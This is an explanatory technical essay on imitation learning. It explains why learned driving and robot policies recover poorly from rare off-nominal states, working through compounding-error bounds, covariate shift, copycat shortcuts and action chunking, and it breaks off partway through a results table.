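# Why learned policies recover poorly from rare failure states

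## Policies, failure states and recovery

A neural network can learn to keep a car in its lane from recordings of people driving well. Training adjusts the network until the steering it computes from each camera image matches the driver's. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain hours of corrections of a few centimeters but almost no examples of steering back from a meter off center. If a gust of wind or the network's own error puts the car there, the network has to steer from a view that was rare in its training data. The car also has little room left, because in a lane 3.7 meters wide, a car of ordinary width that is a meter off center already has its outer wheels on the line.

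Robot arms and software agents built on language models both learn mostly from runs that go well, and they tend to be least reliable once something has gone wrong.

### Learning to act

A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. In the lane-keeping car, the policy is the trained network, which takes recent camera images as input and outputs a steering command. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes a real policy of this type, which the company comma.ai has put into a driver-assistance system for ordinary cars. The network steers, and a conventional adaptive cruise control handles the speed.

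The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next. In the driving example, it includes the car's position in the lane, its heading and speed, the curve of the road, and the other traffic. Cameras capture only part of the state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions over one run, and the *horizon*, written T, is the number of decisions in that run. At twenty steering decisions a second, a ten-minute drive has a horizon of 12,000.

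The *expert* is the person or system that supplies the actions to copy. For the car this is a human driver, but it can also be a scripted controller or an already trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). *Behavior cloning*, the simplest way to copy an expert, applies ordinary supervised learning to recorded pairs of state and action. It searches for the network settings that minimize the average discrepancy between the network's action and the expert's. This average is taken over the recorded states, which are states the expert reached.

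*Reinforcement learning* does not use the expert's actions. The car drives, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, perhaps a point for every second in the lane and a large penalty for leaving it. Training then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely.

### Whose states the training covers

Every policy has a *state distribution*, which is how often each state occurs when that policy is in control. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, define it as the average of the distributions of states at each of the T steps in a run. A histogram of the human driver's lane position would have a narrow peak around the center of the lane. The network's would be somewhat wider, for reasons that Santana lists: a network may be too small to reproduce the expert's decisions, the recordings are finite, sensors are noisy and steering commands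 act with a delay. None of these has to be large to widen the histogram, because at 30 meters per second, an uncorrected heading error of one degree carries the car about half a meter sideways every second.

*Covariate shift* is a difference between the states a policy was trained on and the states it meets in use. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that behavior cloning samples states from the expert's distribution during training, whereas the policy in operation samples them from its own. As an invented example, suppose the human driver is close to the line in one frame out of 10,000, and the network steers wrongly in half of such frames. These errors add only 0.00005 to the average error rate that training minimizes. If the network's own driving puts the car close to the line one percent of the time, the same weakness adds 0.005,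 a hundred times as much, because such frames now make up more of the average. Each mistake can also lead to a state where further mistakes are more likely, so the shift can grow, a process called compounding error.

More recordings of the same kind help less than one might hope, because even very large driving logs hold few examples of recovery. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) points out that people drive hundreds of thousands of miles before they see a traffic incident. *SAFER* (2026) notes that demonstrations without mistakes also contain no corrections. An engineer can't take the right action for a state the human never visited directly from the log either. According to *Lao Siji* (2026), a study of comma.ai's open-source driving software, the log describes a different position, time and phase of the surrounding traffic. The human's steering was right for a car in the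 middle of the lane, and a car a meter to the side that copied it would stay off-center.

The recordings lack *on-policy data*, meaning data gathered in states that the learner itself reached. Reinforcement learning routinely produces such data. In imitation learning, someone has to let the learner act and then supply the correct actions for the states it reached.

The same distinction applies to testing. *Open-loop evaluation* scores predictions on recorded states. The test feeds the network a frame, compares its steering with the human's, and moves to the next recorded frame regardless of the network's output. *Closed-loop evaluation* lets the policy steer, so each prediction helps determine the next frame. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in terms of distributions, with open-loop tests scoring the policy on the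 expert's states and closed-loop tests scoring it on the states the policy itself brings about. A network that always steers slightly too far to the right looks nearly perfect in an open-loop test, because every new frame puts the car back where the human had it, but in a closed-loop test the small errors can add up until the car crosses the lane line. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore holds that open-loop tests cannot measure recovery at all, though they may be useful for checking how well a model fits the logs.

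### Off-nominal states and where they come from

Engineers call the planned course of an operation nominal. An *off-nominal state* is one outside the normal course of the task, such as that of the car a meter off center. Such states are also loosely called "failure states", which can mislead because nothing need have failed yet. *System Health Management Methodology/Handbook/Textbook*, a set of NASA slides (Johnson, 2010), defines an anomaly as unexpected performance and a failure as unacceptable performance. By these definitions, a car that has drifted to the line but not over it is an anomaly, though it is only a second or two from failure.

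"Off-nominal" describes a state's relation to the task, while "unfamiliar" describes its relation to the training data. Road markings in an unusual color may be unfamiliar to a network even when the drive is going exactly to plan. A position one meter off center is off-nominal, but it would be familiar to a network that had practiced from there a thousand times. Off-nominal states are so often unfamiliar only because training data come mostly from nominal runs, and engineers are free to change that.

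*Recovery* is action that brings the system from an off-nominal state back to normal operation or to a safe stop. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of recovery tests for robot arms, uses a stricter definition. The policy must reassess the situation, correct what is wrong and then continue the original task, so a robot that merely halts has not recovered. That standard seems too strict for a car, because pulling over with a burst tire is a good outcome. The paper's criteria for choosing test states are more useful. A state counts as recoverable if the instruction still makes sense and some other policy could complete the task from there, so the tested policy's failure does not prove that recovery was impossible. The tests also exclude deviations that the policy's next actions correct, which are like the small wobbles in every drive.

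Off-nominal states have three distinct sources. One is **the policy's own error**. For example, a driving network may mistake a seam in the asphalt for a lane marking and follow it toward the edge of the road. Such errors are hard to recover from because their cause usually persists. The seam is still in view, and the same network that misread it has to steer the car back.

**An outside fault or disturbance** can put a policy in an unfamiliar state even when the policy has made no mistake. For example, a gust may push a car sideways, the steering motor may respond late, or another driver may swerve. *Stable-BC* (2024) notes that even a car that matches the demonstrated driving can end up in unfamiliar states because the people around it drive differently than before. In software, disturbances include unpredicted sequences of events, out-of-range data values, and trouble with hardware, memory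 or the network, according to NASA's guidance for its software engineers.

The remaining source is **a situation that is entirely new**, such as a construction zone with two contradictory sets of lane markings. Nothing has displaced the car, and there may be no earlier good state to return to. Li and colleagues draw a similar distinction between unfamiliar conditions that a tester sets before the run and states that arise from what the robot does during it. In practice the sources mix, because a policy is especially likely to make errors in a new situation. They still require different data. Letting the learner drive reveals its habitual errors, and deliberately pushing the car off course covers the disturbances that somebody thought of, but neither method helps much with a construction zone that no one foresaw.

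### The four parts of recovery

Recovery requires detecting a problem, estimating the system's state, choosing a corrective action or a safe stop, and resuming the task. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others work.

A learned policy can miss even an obvious failure. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot arm that misses the bowl it was meant to grasp and carries its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. A separate monitor can watch for failures, but it will miss some too. The one in *RESETTLE* (2026) is triggered when the policy's proposed actions are inconsistent with one another, so it doesn't detect a robot that has seized the wrong object but keeps producing consistent proposals. In *Fault Management Metrics*, a paper on spacecraft, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues explain that setting a monitor's threshold closer to normal behavior catches more failures but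 also raises more false alarms, and that each false alarm is a failure scenario that would not exist without the monitor. For example, a car that brakes hard on an empty highway because its camera image blurred has created a new danger.

Even if the lane-keeping car detects a problem, it can still misjudge its state. Suppose it now appears in the image to be a meter to the right of center. The car may have drifted, in which case it should steer left. But it may still be in the middle of the lane with a camera that was knocked out of alignment, and steering left would then take it over the line. A single image can fit both explanations. A policy can also misjudge the goal. In another of the *RESETTLE* cases, the robot approaches a wine bottle when the instruction was to open a drawer, and adjusting the arm's position can't correct that error.

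The right response depends on how much has gone wrong. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026), a framework for robot control, halts the robot, diagnoses the cause and picks the simplest remedy that should suffice. The remedies range from repeating the last movement, through computing a new path, to making a new plan from a fresh view of the scene. A car on a highway can't pause like this. It must correct gently enough not to overshoot into the next lane, but fast enough to act before the effects of the failure spread, a requirement Johnson stresses for spacecraft. Sometimes the right choice is to give up the task and pursue a different goal. Johnson's example is a launch abort, which abandons the mission to protect the crew. The equivalent for a car is pulling onto the hard shoulder. Halting when in doubt is a worse policy for cars than for robot arms because stopping in a moving lane is unsafe.

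*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two ways to resume a task after a failure. The robot can carry on from wherever the failure left it, so that finished work isn't lost, or it can put things back into a familiar arrangement and retry from there. A car that has swerved back into its lane may have passed its exit in the meantime, and a plan that still includes the exit would now be dangerous to follow. Resuming can also fail because time runs out. In *RESETTLE*, some robots begin a recovery but reach their action limit before they finish the task.

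Johnson and colleagues treat a similar sequence of detection, diagnosis, decision and response as a chain of conditional probabilities, each counting only the cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, given success in the steps before it, the whole recovery succeeds about 66% of the time. A network that turns images directly into steering has no separate component for each step, and a well-trained one may drift back to the center without any internal process that could be called detection. Dividing recovery into steps still helps an outside observer diagnose failures, because more practice at steering back will not help a car that fails because it mistakes the shoulder for a lane.

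### Why good performance hides poor recovery

Let p be the share of runs in which a policy enters an off-nominal state that would ruin the run without recovery, and r the share of those cases in which it recovers. Leaving other failures aside, the policy fails in p × (1 − r) of its runs. If a mediocre policy has a p of one in ten, it succeeds in 99 percent of runs when r is 90 percent and in 91 percent when r is 10 percent. A test of a thousand runs would easily detect that difference. If better ordinary driving lowers p to one in a thousand, the success rates become 99.99 and 99.91 percent. The same test would then contain about one off-nominal state on average, which is too few to tell whether the policy recovers 90 percent of the time or 10 percent.

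The central difficulty is that a better policy visits failure states less often, so its ordinary data and test scores contain less information about how it behaves there. Closed-loop testing has the same problem, because it also samples states only as often as the policy reaches them. Gathering a hundred examples of recovery takes a thousand drives with the mediocre policy and a hundred thousand with the good one. Li and colleagues ran into this when they assembled their tests. On one of their two platforms, the policies succeeded so often that some kinds of deviation seldom occurred, and human operators had to steer the simulated robot into them.

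Rare failure states may hardly matter for a single car on familiar roads, but if p, the chance of entering one on a given drive, is one in a thousand, a fleet that makes a million drives will still enter about a thousand of them. Because p depends on both the policy and its surroundings, a wet autumn or a badly marked detour can suddenly raise it tenfold. How many of the affected cars leave the road then depends on r, the chance of recovery, and driving in good conditions will have produced almost no data about r.

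## How one mistake leads to more in imitation learning

Suppose a lane-keeping network steers differently from the human driver in one of every thousand recorded frames. Ten seconds of driving, or 200 decisions, should then contain about 0.2 mistakes. That estimate assumes the network keeps receiving frames like the recorded ones, which may not hold after a mistake.

### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the cost of a learner's mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, as restated in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online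 Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011). With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, this bound is 40, whereas it would be 0.2 if it grew linearly, as Tε.

Until its first mistake, the learner has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states and the measured error rate ε applies. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is thus at most Tε. After the first mistake nothing is known about the learner's behavior, so the proof uses the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. There are at most T such steps, which gives a bound of T × Tε = T²ε. Sokolov (2018), in the lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning*, adds up the cost step by step. If the error rate is the same at every step, his sum is T(T+1)ε/2, about half the bound, because fewer steps remain after a later mistake.

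The expected cost reaches the full T²ε only if the mistakes come early. Sokolov's example has three states. From the starting state, the expert always moves to a good state and stays there at no cost. The learner does the same, except that with probability Tε it takes the wrong action at the start and lands in a bad state, where every step costs 1. The start is only one of the expert's T steps, so the learner's average error rate on the expert's states is Tε divided by T, which is ε. Its expected cost is T²ε. With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the learner takes the wrong action at the start in 20 percent of runs and incurs a cost of 200 each time, for an average of 40. It also picks the wrong action every time it is in the bad state, but these mistakes don't count toward its error rate because the expert never visits that state. Janson's *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (2024) presents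 the same example with rewards instead of costs and finds a loss of εT(T−1), or 39.8.

The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/T, because otherwise it is at least T, the most steps a run can lose. For a ten-minute drive of 12,000 decisions, the error rate must be below one in 12,000. Loss grows only linearly in T if the learner has error rate ε in the states it reaches itself and the expert could recover from any mistake with little further loss. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that loss can grow exponentially when actions are continuous.

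### What recovery does to the total

The proof assumes the worst about every step after the first mistake, which amounts to assuming that the learner never recovers. An invented, highly simplified model of a car shows how much this assumption matters. At each step of normal driving, the car has a probability ε = 0.001 of entering an off-nominal state, and every step it spends there counts as bad.

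If the car never recovers, the chance that it is off-nominal at step t is 1 − (1−ε)^t. Summed over T steps, this gives an expected T − (1−ε)(1−(1−ε)^T)/ε off-nominal steps, or about 18.8 for T = 200 and ε = 0.001. If the car corrects each error at once, the expected number is Tε, or 0.2. At the same error rate, the car that never recovers is expected to spend more than ninety times as many steps off-nominal.

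Most policies would fall somewhere between these extremes. Let r be the chance of returning to normal driving at each off-nominal step, which is different from the share of failures that eventually end in recovery. In the long run, the car must leave normal driving as often as it returns. If s is the share of time it spends off-nominal, then (1−s) × ε = s × r, which gives s = ε/(ε+r).

| Chance of returning, per step (r) | Average time off-nominal after an error | Bad steps in a run of 200 | Long-run share of time off-nominal |
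|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.4 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 1.9 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 10.9 | 9% |
| 0 | no return | 18.8 | 100% |

The long-run share of time spent off-nominal depends only on the ratio of the error rate ε to the recovery rate r, so doubling r helps as much as halving ε. The behavior cloning loss measures ε on the expert's states but barely reflects r, because the recordings contain few states that require recovery. A new version of the network could halve ε to 0.0005 and look clearly better by this loss, even if r fell from 0.5 to 0.01 and the time spent off-nominal rose from 0.2 percent to almost 5 percent.

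A real car's r would not be constant. It would probably shrink as the car moved farther from the center of the lane, and it would be zero after a crash. The model also doesn't account for a second in the ditch being much worse than a second near the line.

An older example, which Sokolov's slides credit to Kääriäinen, is a special case of this model. A program labels a sequence whose correct labels are all the same, using each label as an input for the next. At each step, it switches to the other label with probability ε. Once it is wrong, it stays wrong until a second mistake switches it back, so r equals ε and in the long run half the labels are wrong. In a sequence of 200 with ε = 0.001, about 17.7 labels are wrong on average, nearly as many as if the program could never recover.

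### Three regimes of covariate shift

The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and practitioners have often found that behavior cloning works well. Spencer and colleagues explain this by sorting imitation problems into three regimes. The regime depends on whether any policy the learner could represent matches the expert exactly, and whether the expert's demonstrations include the states the learner will reach.

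In the *easy* regime, some available policy matches the expert, so enough data and a flexible enough network can push ε, and with it T²ε, toward zero. In the *hard* regime, no available policy matches the expert, perhaps because the learner sees less than the expert did, and the learner also reaches states the expert never visits. Some error is then unavoidable, and the demonstrations don't show what to do after it. Spencer and colleagues argue that quadratic growth is inevitable in this regime unless the expert remains available to answer questions.

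They call the regime between these *Goldilocks*. No available policy matches the expert, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so the learner reaches any state at most C times as often as the expert does. On average, behavior cloning then disagrees with the expert at most CTε or T²ε times, whichever is smaller. In the earlier example, where the network was close to the line a hundred times as often as the human, C is 100 if no other state has a higher ratio. With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the bound falls from 40 disagreements to 20.

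Spencer and colleagues propose to remove the factor C by using a simulator, without querying the expert again. Their method, ALICE, runs the learner in the simulator, estimates how much more often the learner reaches each state than the expert does, and weights the recorded demonstrations by that ratio. A frame close to the line would count a hundred times as much as before. In theory this makes the extra cost linear in T, but the analysis assumes unlimited data, and data on rare states are scarce. A log of a million frames would contain about a hundred frames close to the line, and training would depend heavily on those hundred. In practice the method often shrinks the estimated weights toward equality to keep a few very large ones from dominating, but this also loses part of the correction.

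There is little evidence that many real problems belong to the Goldilocks regime, and Spencer and colleagues present the idea as speculation. They could not show ALICE's advantage on the usual benchmarks because plain behavior cloning already did almost as well as possible. They trained behavior cloning on 25 expert runs in each of seven simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure walk, and in nearly every task it scored within the expert's own margin of variation. When they repeated experiments in which others had reported poor results for behavior cloning, better optimization and different networks produced reasonable scores. They concluded that the benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers encounter in real systems. Good scores on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle a state its expert seldom visited.

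### When the horizon drops out

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) made the easy regime precise for finite amounts of data when behavior cloning uses *log loss*. The loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. Added up over a run, these losses equal the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimizing this sum therefore fits the policy to complete runs, and each demonstration counts as one data point however many steps it has.

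*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the guarantee. Suppose the learner chooses from a set of |Π| policies that includes the expert's, and trains on n independent demonstrations. Let D be the Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's probability distributions over runs, which measures how much they differ and is zero when they are identical. With probability at least 1 − δ, D² is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. If each whole run is scored between 0 and 1, the learner's expected score is at most D below the expert's. For a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, D is at most about 0.06. The horizon T does not appear in the formula, so this bound is the same for runs of 200 steps and 20,000 steps.

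The guarantee depends on three conditions:

- **The policy class is well specified**, which means that it contains the expert's policy.
- **The class does not grow with the horizon.** A network that uses the same weights at every step satisfies this. If the learner trained a separate policy for each step, log |Π| would be proportional to T and the horizon would return.
- **The score for a whole run stays between 0 and 1.** If each step can cost up to 1, a run can cost up to T, and the guaranteed gap becomes T times D. The share of steps lost still doesn't depend on the horizon, but their number grows linearly.

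This result is consistent with the quadratic bound because ε can shrink as runs get longer. In the three-state example, the learner only has to get the first decision right, and n demonstrations contain n examples of that decision whatever their length. Suppose that after training it still takes the wrong turn with probability q. Its average error rate ε is then q/T, so the bound T²ε equals qT, which is linear in T. The bound grows quadratically only if ε stays fixed as T grows, and Foster, Block and Misra showed that it need not stay fixed in a well-specified problem. The choice of loss also matters, because log loss gives better dependence on the horizon than squared error or a count of wrong actions, even when the policy class contains the expert.

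The result does not show that the learner can recover, since even a policy with r = 0 can satisfy its guarantee by rarely departing from the expert's behavior across whole runs. If the car in the example follows the human in 95 percent of drives and goes off the road with no ability to recover in the rest, its expected score may still be within 0.06 of the human's. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) similarly argues that, in continuous control, training on the expert's data can ensure only that the learner agrees with the expert near the expert's own trajectories, so some dependence on the horizon may be unavoidable in general. The guarantee also assumes that the learner will operate under the same conditions as the demonstrations, so it does not cover a gust of wind that the human never encountered.

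### When no available policy matches the expert

In practice, the condition most likely to fail is that the policy class contains the expert's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the learner may lack information the expert had, may use only the current observation when the expert also used past ones, or may be a small model trained to copy a large one. They show that training with log loss can then do much worse than the best policy in the class. If that policy's squared distance from the expert is D², training can settle on one whose squared distance is of order T × D². More data does not help, because the worse policy has the lower expected log loss.

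Rohatgi and colleagues then found that a better algorithm could avoid this in principle. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, keeps the loss within a constant factor of the best available policy's at any horizon, but it requires solving a nested optimization problem that is impractical for large models. They also proved that any objective that sums losses over individual steps, including behavior cloning as engineers normally practice it, incurs a factor proportional to T in the worst case.

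Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, narrowed the gap for one simple family, linear models that generate sequences of zeros and ones. They found an efficient algorithm whose error amplification factor grows no faster than the square root of T. They also proved, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, that no efficient algorithm returning a model from the same family can do better across all problem sizes. For T = 200 the square root is about 14, so the improvement is large if the constants are similar.

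Their example of how log loss goes wrong uses a model with a single adjustable parameter that must serve two contexts. In the common context, the correct output is a series of fair coin flips. In the other, which occurs in one run out of T, it is all ones. Setting the parameter to 0 is exactly right for the common context and badly wrong for the rare one, and this is close to the best the model can do. Minimizing log loss sets the parameter to 1 instead, because at 0 the model incurs a penalty at each of T steps in the rare context. Even after weighting by how rarely that context occurs, the total penalty is large enough to outweigh the penalty for a slight bias in all the ordinary runs. That bias is tiny at each step but detectable over a whole run.

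A rare situation in which the policy errs at every step for a long time can distort what the policy does everywhere else. The usual worry is the opposite, that training ignores rare states because they add little to the average loss, which is true of a rare situation in which the policy errs only once. Jiang and colleagues point out that the effect occurs even with infinite data and no covariate shift, so it is a separate source of error from the one Ross and Bagnell described. The figures from Jiang and colleagues are not predictions for a driving network, which is neither linear nor limited to two outputs.

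The answer also depends on how error is measured. In *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the quantity that log loss minimizes on average. By this measure, the learner comes within a constant factor of the best available policy at any horizon. The dependence on T appears instead in the error caused by limited data, where it is linear and unavoidable. They prefer it there because more data can reduce that error. But KL divergence gives very heavy weight to any run that is almost impossible under the policy. In the coin-flip example, every available parameter therefore scores poorly, including the one that is right in all but one run out of T, so coming close to the best of them is a modest achievement. The two papers give the same account of what log loss does but differ on whether to call the result an amplified error.

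### Policies that copy their own last action

One kind of shortcut gives a policy a very low error rate but almost no ability to recover from mistakes. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learns from a human how to stop at a yellow light. The car's network receives the previous action as one of its inputs. People keep braking once they have started, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, and the network learns to rely on it. On the road, the network brakes once by mistake, receives that braking as its previous action, and brakes again.

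High accuracy on recorded data can hide this problem. Suppose the driver switches between accelerator and brake once every ten seconds, or once every 200 frames. A policy that only repeats the previous action is wrong only in the frames where the driver switches, so its open-loop accuracy is 99.5 percent, but in a closed-loop test it never changes pedals.

Researchers disagree about the cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called the problem causal confusion in 2019, because the policy mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for the cause of that action. A telling symptom is that the policy drives worse when given more information. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner could observe every relevant variable in the experiments at issue, so there was no hidden common cause to confuse it. They argue that behavior cloning would have found the right policy with unlimited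 data covering all situations. In their view, the problem is ordinary covariate shift, made severe because the policy's output feeds directly back into its input.

Which account is correct depends on whether the expert reacted to something missing from the recordings. If a driver brakes because of a siren and the log contains only camera images, more data of the same kind will not reveal the reason. Spencer and colleagues accept that the causal account is correct in such cases. If the log is complete, better coverage or a correction for the shift should be enough.

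Hiding the past from the network seems an obvious remedy, and engineers have tried partial versions of it. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system that left out the car's past motion in half of its training examples, so that the network had to use other cues. It also describes a training penalty that discourages a policy from retaining information about past actions. Another approach gives more weight to the frames where the expert's action changes, which a copying policy gets wrong.

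The shortcut can also persist without the input it first used. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone's policy copied the last velocity command it had sent. When the researchers withheld that command, the policy relied on the drone's measured velocity instead. A vehicle's speed reveals much about its controller's recent commands, but a policy can hardly fly or drive without some measure of speed. Other tasks, including the four real and three simulated robot tasks in *BPP* (2026), require memory, so their policies must receive the history that makes copying possible.

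## Error growth in robots and other continuous systems

The T²ε bound counts the steps at which the learner's action differs from the expert's. This works for discrete choices, such as moves in a board game, but a steering angle or a joint torque can take any value in a range. If a network steers 2.31 degrees where the driver steered 2.30, that counts as a mistake. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie give the example of a learner that sees n exact points on an unknown curve and must predict the rest. Its error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, yet in the worst case its predictions are never exactly right. The error rate ε is then 1 however much data the learner has, which makes the bound uninformative. The horizon-free guarantee for log loss fails for the same reason. Rounding every angle to the nearest tenth of a degree would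 make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors could themselves grow over the run.

When actions are continuous, the effect of small errors depends on whether deviations shrink or grow. Suppose a network adds one millimeter of sideways error at every step, and each step multiplies the existing deviation by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 10 millimeters. If it is 1, the deviation reaches 20 centimeters after 200 steps. If it is 1.05, the deviation passes one meter after 81 steps, or about four seconds at twenty decisions a second.

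Control engineers describe this with the idea of *stability*. In the strict sense used here, a system is stable if two copies that start a distance d apart and receive the same actions are at most Cρᵗd apart after t steps, where C and ρ are constants and ρ is less than 1. The effect of a difference between their actions must fade at the same rate, so a constant difference of δ adds at most Cδ/(1−ρ) to the distance between them. A system is *open-loop stable* if this holds for actions fixed in advance, as it does for a marble in a bowl. It is *closed-loop stable* under a particular policy if this holds while that policy reacts to what happens. A broomstick balanced on a palm is not open-loop stable, but it can be closed-loop stable if the person balancing it is skilled.

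### An exponential lower bound

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved that an imitator's error can grow exponentially even when the system is stable in both ways and the expert is smooth, meaning that the expert's action changes only gradually with the state. They constructed a family of such problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator can have an error in use of at least about 1.05ᵀ times the error that the best training could achieve on the expert's states. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is. For T = 200, the factor is about 17,000. More data helps little, because halving the training error makes up for only 14 extra steps.

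The proof applies to any training method that uses only demonstrations as data and produces a smooth policy that reacts only to the current state. This includes behavior cloning and reinforcement learning from recorded data, even when the learner knows how the task will be scored. Adding the same random noise to the policy's actions in every state doesn't help.

The argument centers on two systems that the learner can't tell apart. Each has a state with two coordinates, here called the visible and hidden directions. The numbers below follow from one setting of the paper's construction.

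1. **The demonstrations look the same.** The expert's runs show responses only in the visible direction, where the two systems and their two experts behave identically.
2. **The hidden direction needs opposite corrections.** Before any correction there, each step multiplies a deviation by 1.2 in the first system and by −0.95 in the second, where it swings to the other side. Each expert cancels the multiplier of its own system. In the other system, the same response would produce a multiplier of 2.15 in size.
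3. **The learner has to pick one response.** Close to the expert's path, a smooth policy reacts in proportion to the deviation, which adds the same number to both multipliers. Because 1.2 and −0.95 are 2.15 apart, at least one of the results must be 1.075 or more in size.
4. **A small error sets off the growth.** In some runs the right first action depends on a complicated function that the learner can only approximate. The remaining error lies in the hidden direction, and in one of the two systems it then grows by at least 7.5 percent per step.

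The first system is stable when left alone, despite the multiplier of 1.2, because a deviation in the hidden direction also causes motion in the visible direction, which pushes the deviation back. The expert's demonstrated actions cancel that push, and the expert replaces it with a correction that does not appear in the demonstrations. A learner that copies the visible behavior therefore cancels the push without supplying the correction, whereas a learner that did nothing would be safe.

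The three researchers also simulated a system of this kind. As training went on, the behavior cloning policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its deviation when it controlled the system rose. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy they tried, because the system was stable enough to absorb them.

### Ways around the bound

A one-dimensional example shows what kind of policy can recover. Suppose a deviation grows by a tenth at each step, and the learner doesn't know whether it also switches sides each time. No smooth, fixed response works in both cases, but alternating between the two possible corrections does. If the deviation is one centimeter and the first correction is wrong, the deviation becomes 2.2 centimeters, and the second correction then brings it to zero. A policy with memory can do the same by using the result of its first action to choose the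 next. A policy that picks one of the corrections at random also reaches zero eventually, although the deviation more than doubles with every wrong choice.

Each of these policies breaks a condition of the proof by depending on time, on history or on randomness that varies with the state. Some popular robot policies do too, such as a *diffusion policy*, which generates its action by refining random numbers in several passes and whose randomness can depend on the state. In the simulated system, it deviated less than plain behavior cloning, and it did even better when it executed four or eight actions at a time. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie call this evidence preliminary. They also proved that, for a broad class of smooth random policies, the error in use still either grows exponentially with the horizon or falls more slowly with data than the training error does.

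Better demonstrations can also limit error growth. If the expert's states are spread smoothly around its usual path at every step, and the expert can stabilize the system, the error of ordinary behavior cloning grows only in proportion to T. In the two-system example, a few demonstrations that begin with a deviation in the hidden direction would let the learner identify the right correction. A learner that already had an accurate model of how the system responds to actions would not need these demonstrations, because it could rule out every policy that makes the system unstable.

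If the system may be unstable without feedback, a richer policy is no longer enough. The lower bound becomes proportional to 2ᵀ, so an error of one part in a million can become large within about 20 steps. This bound applies to every policy, including those with memory and randomness. The proof requires a state with many coordinates, but 48 are enough for a horizon of 200, and a robot handling several objects can easily have that many. No method can therefore succeed on all such problems using only the expert's ordinary runs. The learner needs to interact with the expert or the system, or to have demonstrations that someone has deliberately disturbed.

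### Action chunks and the stability they need

Most modern robot policies predict a sequence of actions at once, called an *action chunk*, and execute it without taking new observations. Some act for half a second to a second between observations. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential error growth if the system is open-loop stable. During a chunk, the policy can't amplify its deviations by reacting to them, and the system has time to shrink them before the next observation. The less the system shrinks a deviation per step, the longer the chunk must be. If a system with ρ = 0.9 needs chunks of 20 steps, an otherwise identical one with ρ = 0.99 needs about 210.

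Whether the assumption is realistic depends on what the policy controls. Many robot policies output positions for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there. Two arms that start a little apart and receive the same position commands will end up in nearly the same place. This is less certain once the hand touches an object, because the controller corrects the position of the hand but not of the object. The assumption fails for a car steered by wheel angle. Two cars whose headings differ by one degree will keep moving apart if they receive the same steering commands, so the guarantee for chunks does not cover the lane-keeping network.

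For systems without this stability, Zhang and colleagues collect exploratory data by adding noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations. The recordings then include corrections along the directions where errors would otherwise compound. The expert must be able to stabilize the system, but the learner needs no further help from the expert after the demonstrations are recorded.

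### Measuring whether errors shrink

The theory assumes that errors shrink at a single rate across the whole system. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured the rate state by state in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, from lifting an object to hanging up a tool. At each state, Goyal added a small random error to one movement command and compared the result with an undisturbed copy of the run. The error was about as large as the policy's usual prediction error. Two tasks had no trained policy, so Goyal used the figure from another task. In one version, the robot replayed the rest of its planned actions. In the other, the policy chose a new action at every step, and both copies used the same random numbers so that only the added error could make them differ.

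Goyal then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the separation over 24 steps. He classed a state as growing if the line implied that the separation at least doubled over those steps, as shrinking if it at least halved, and as unresolved if the change was smaller or the eight repetitions varied too much to settle its direction. The table gives the results without replanning for states from the demonstrations in five of the tasks, along with a second fit to only the first eight steps.

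| Task | Shrinking, 24 steps | Unresolved, 24 steps | Growing, 24 steps | Shrinking, 8 steps | Unresolved, 8 steps | Growing, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
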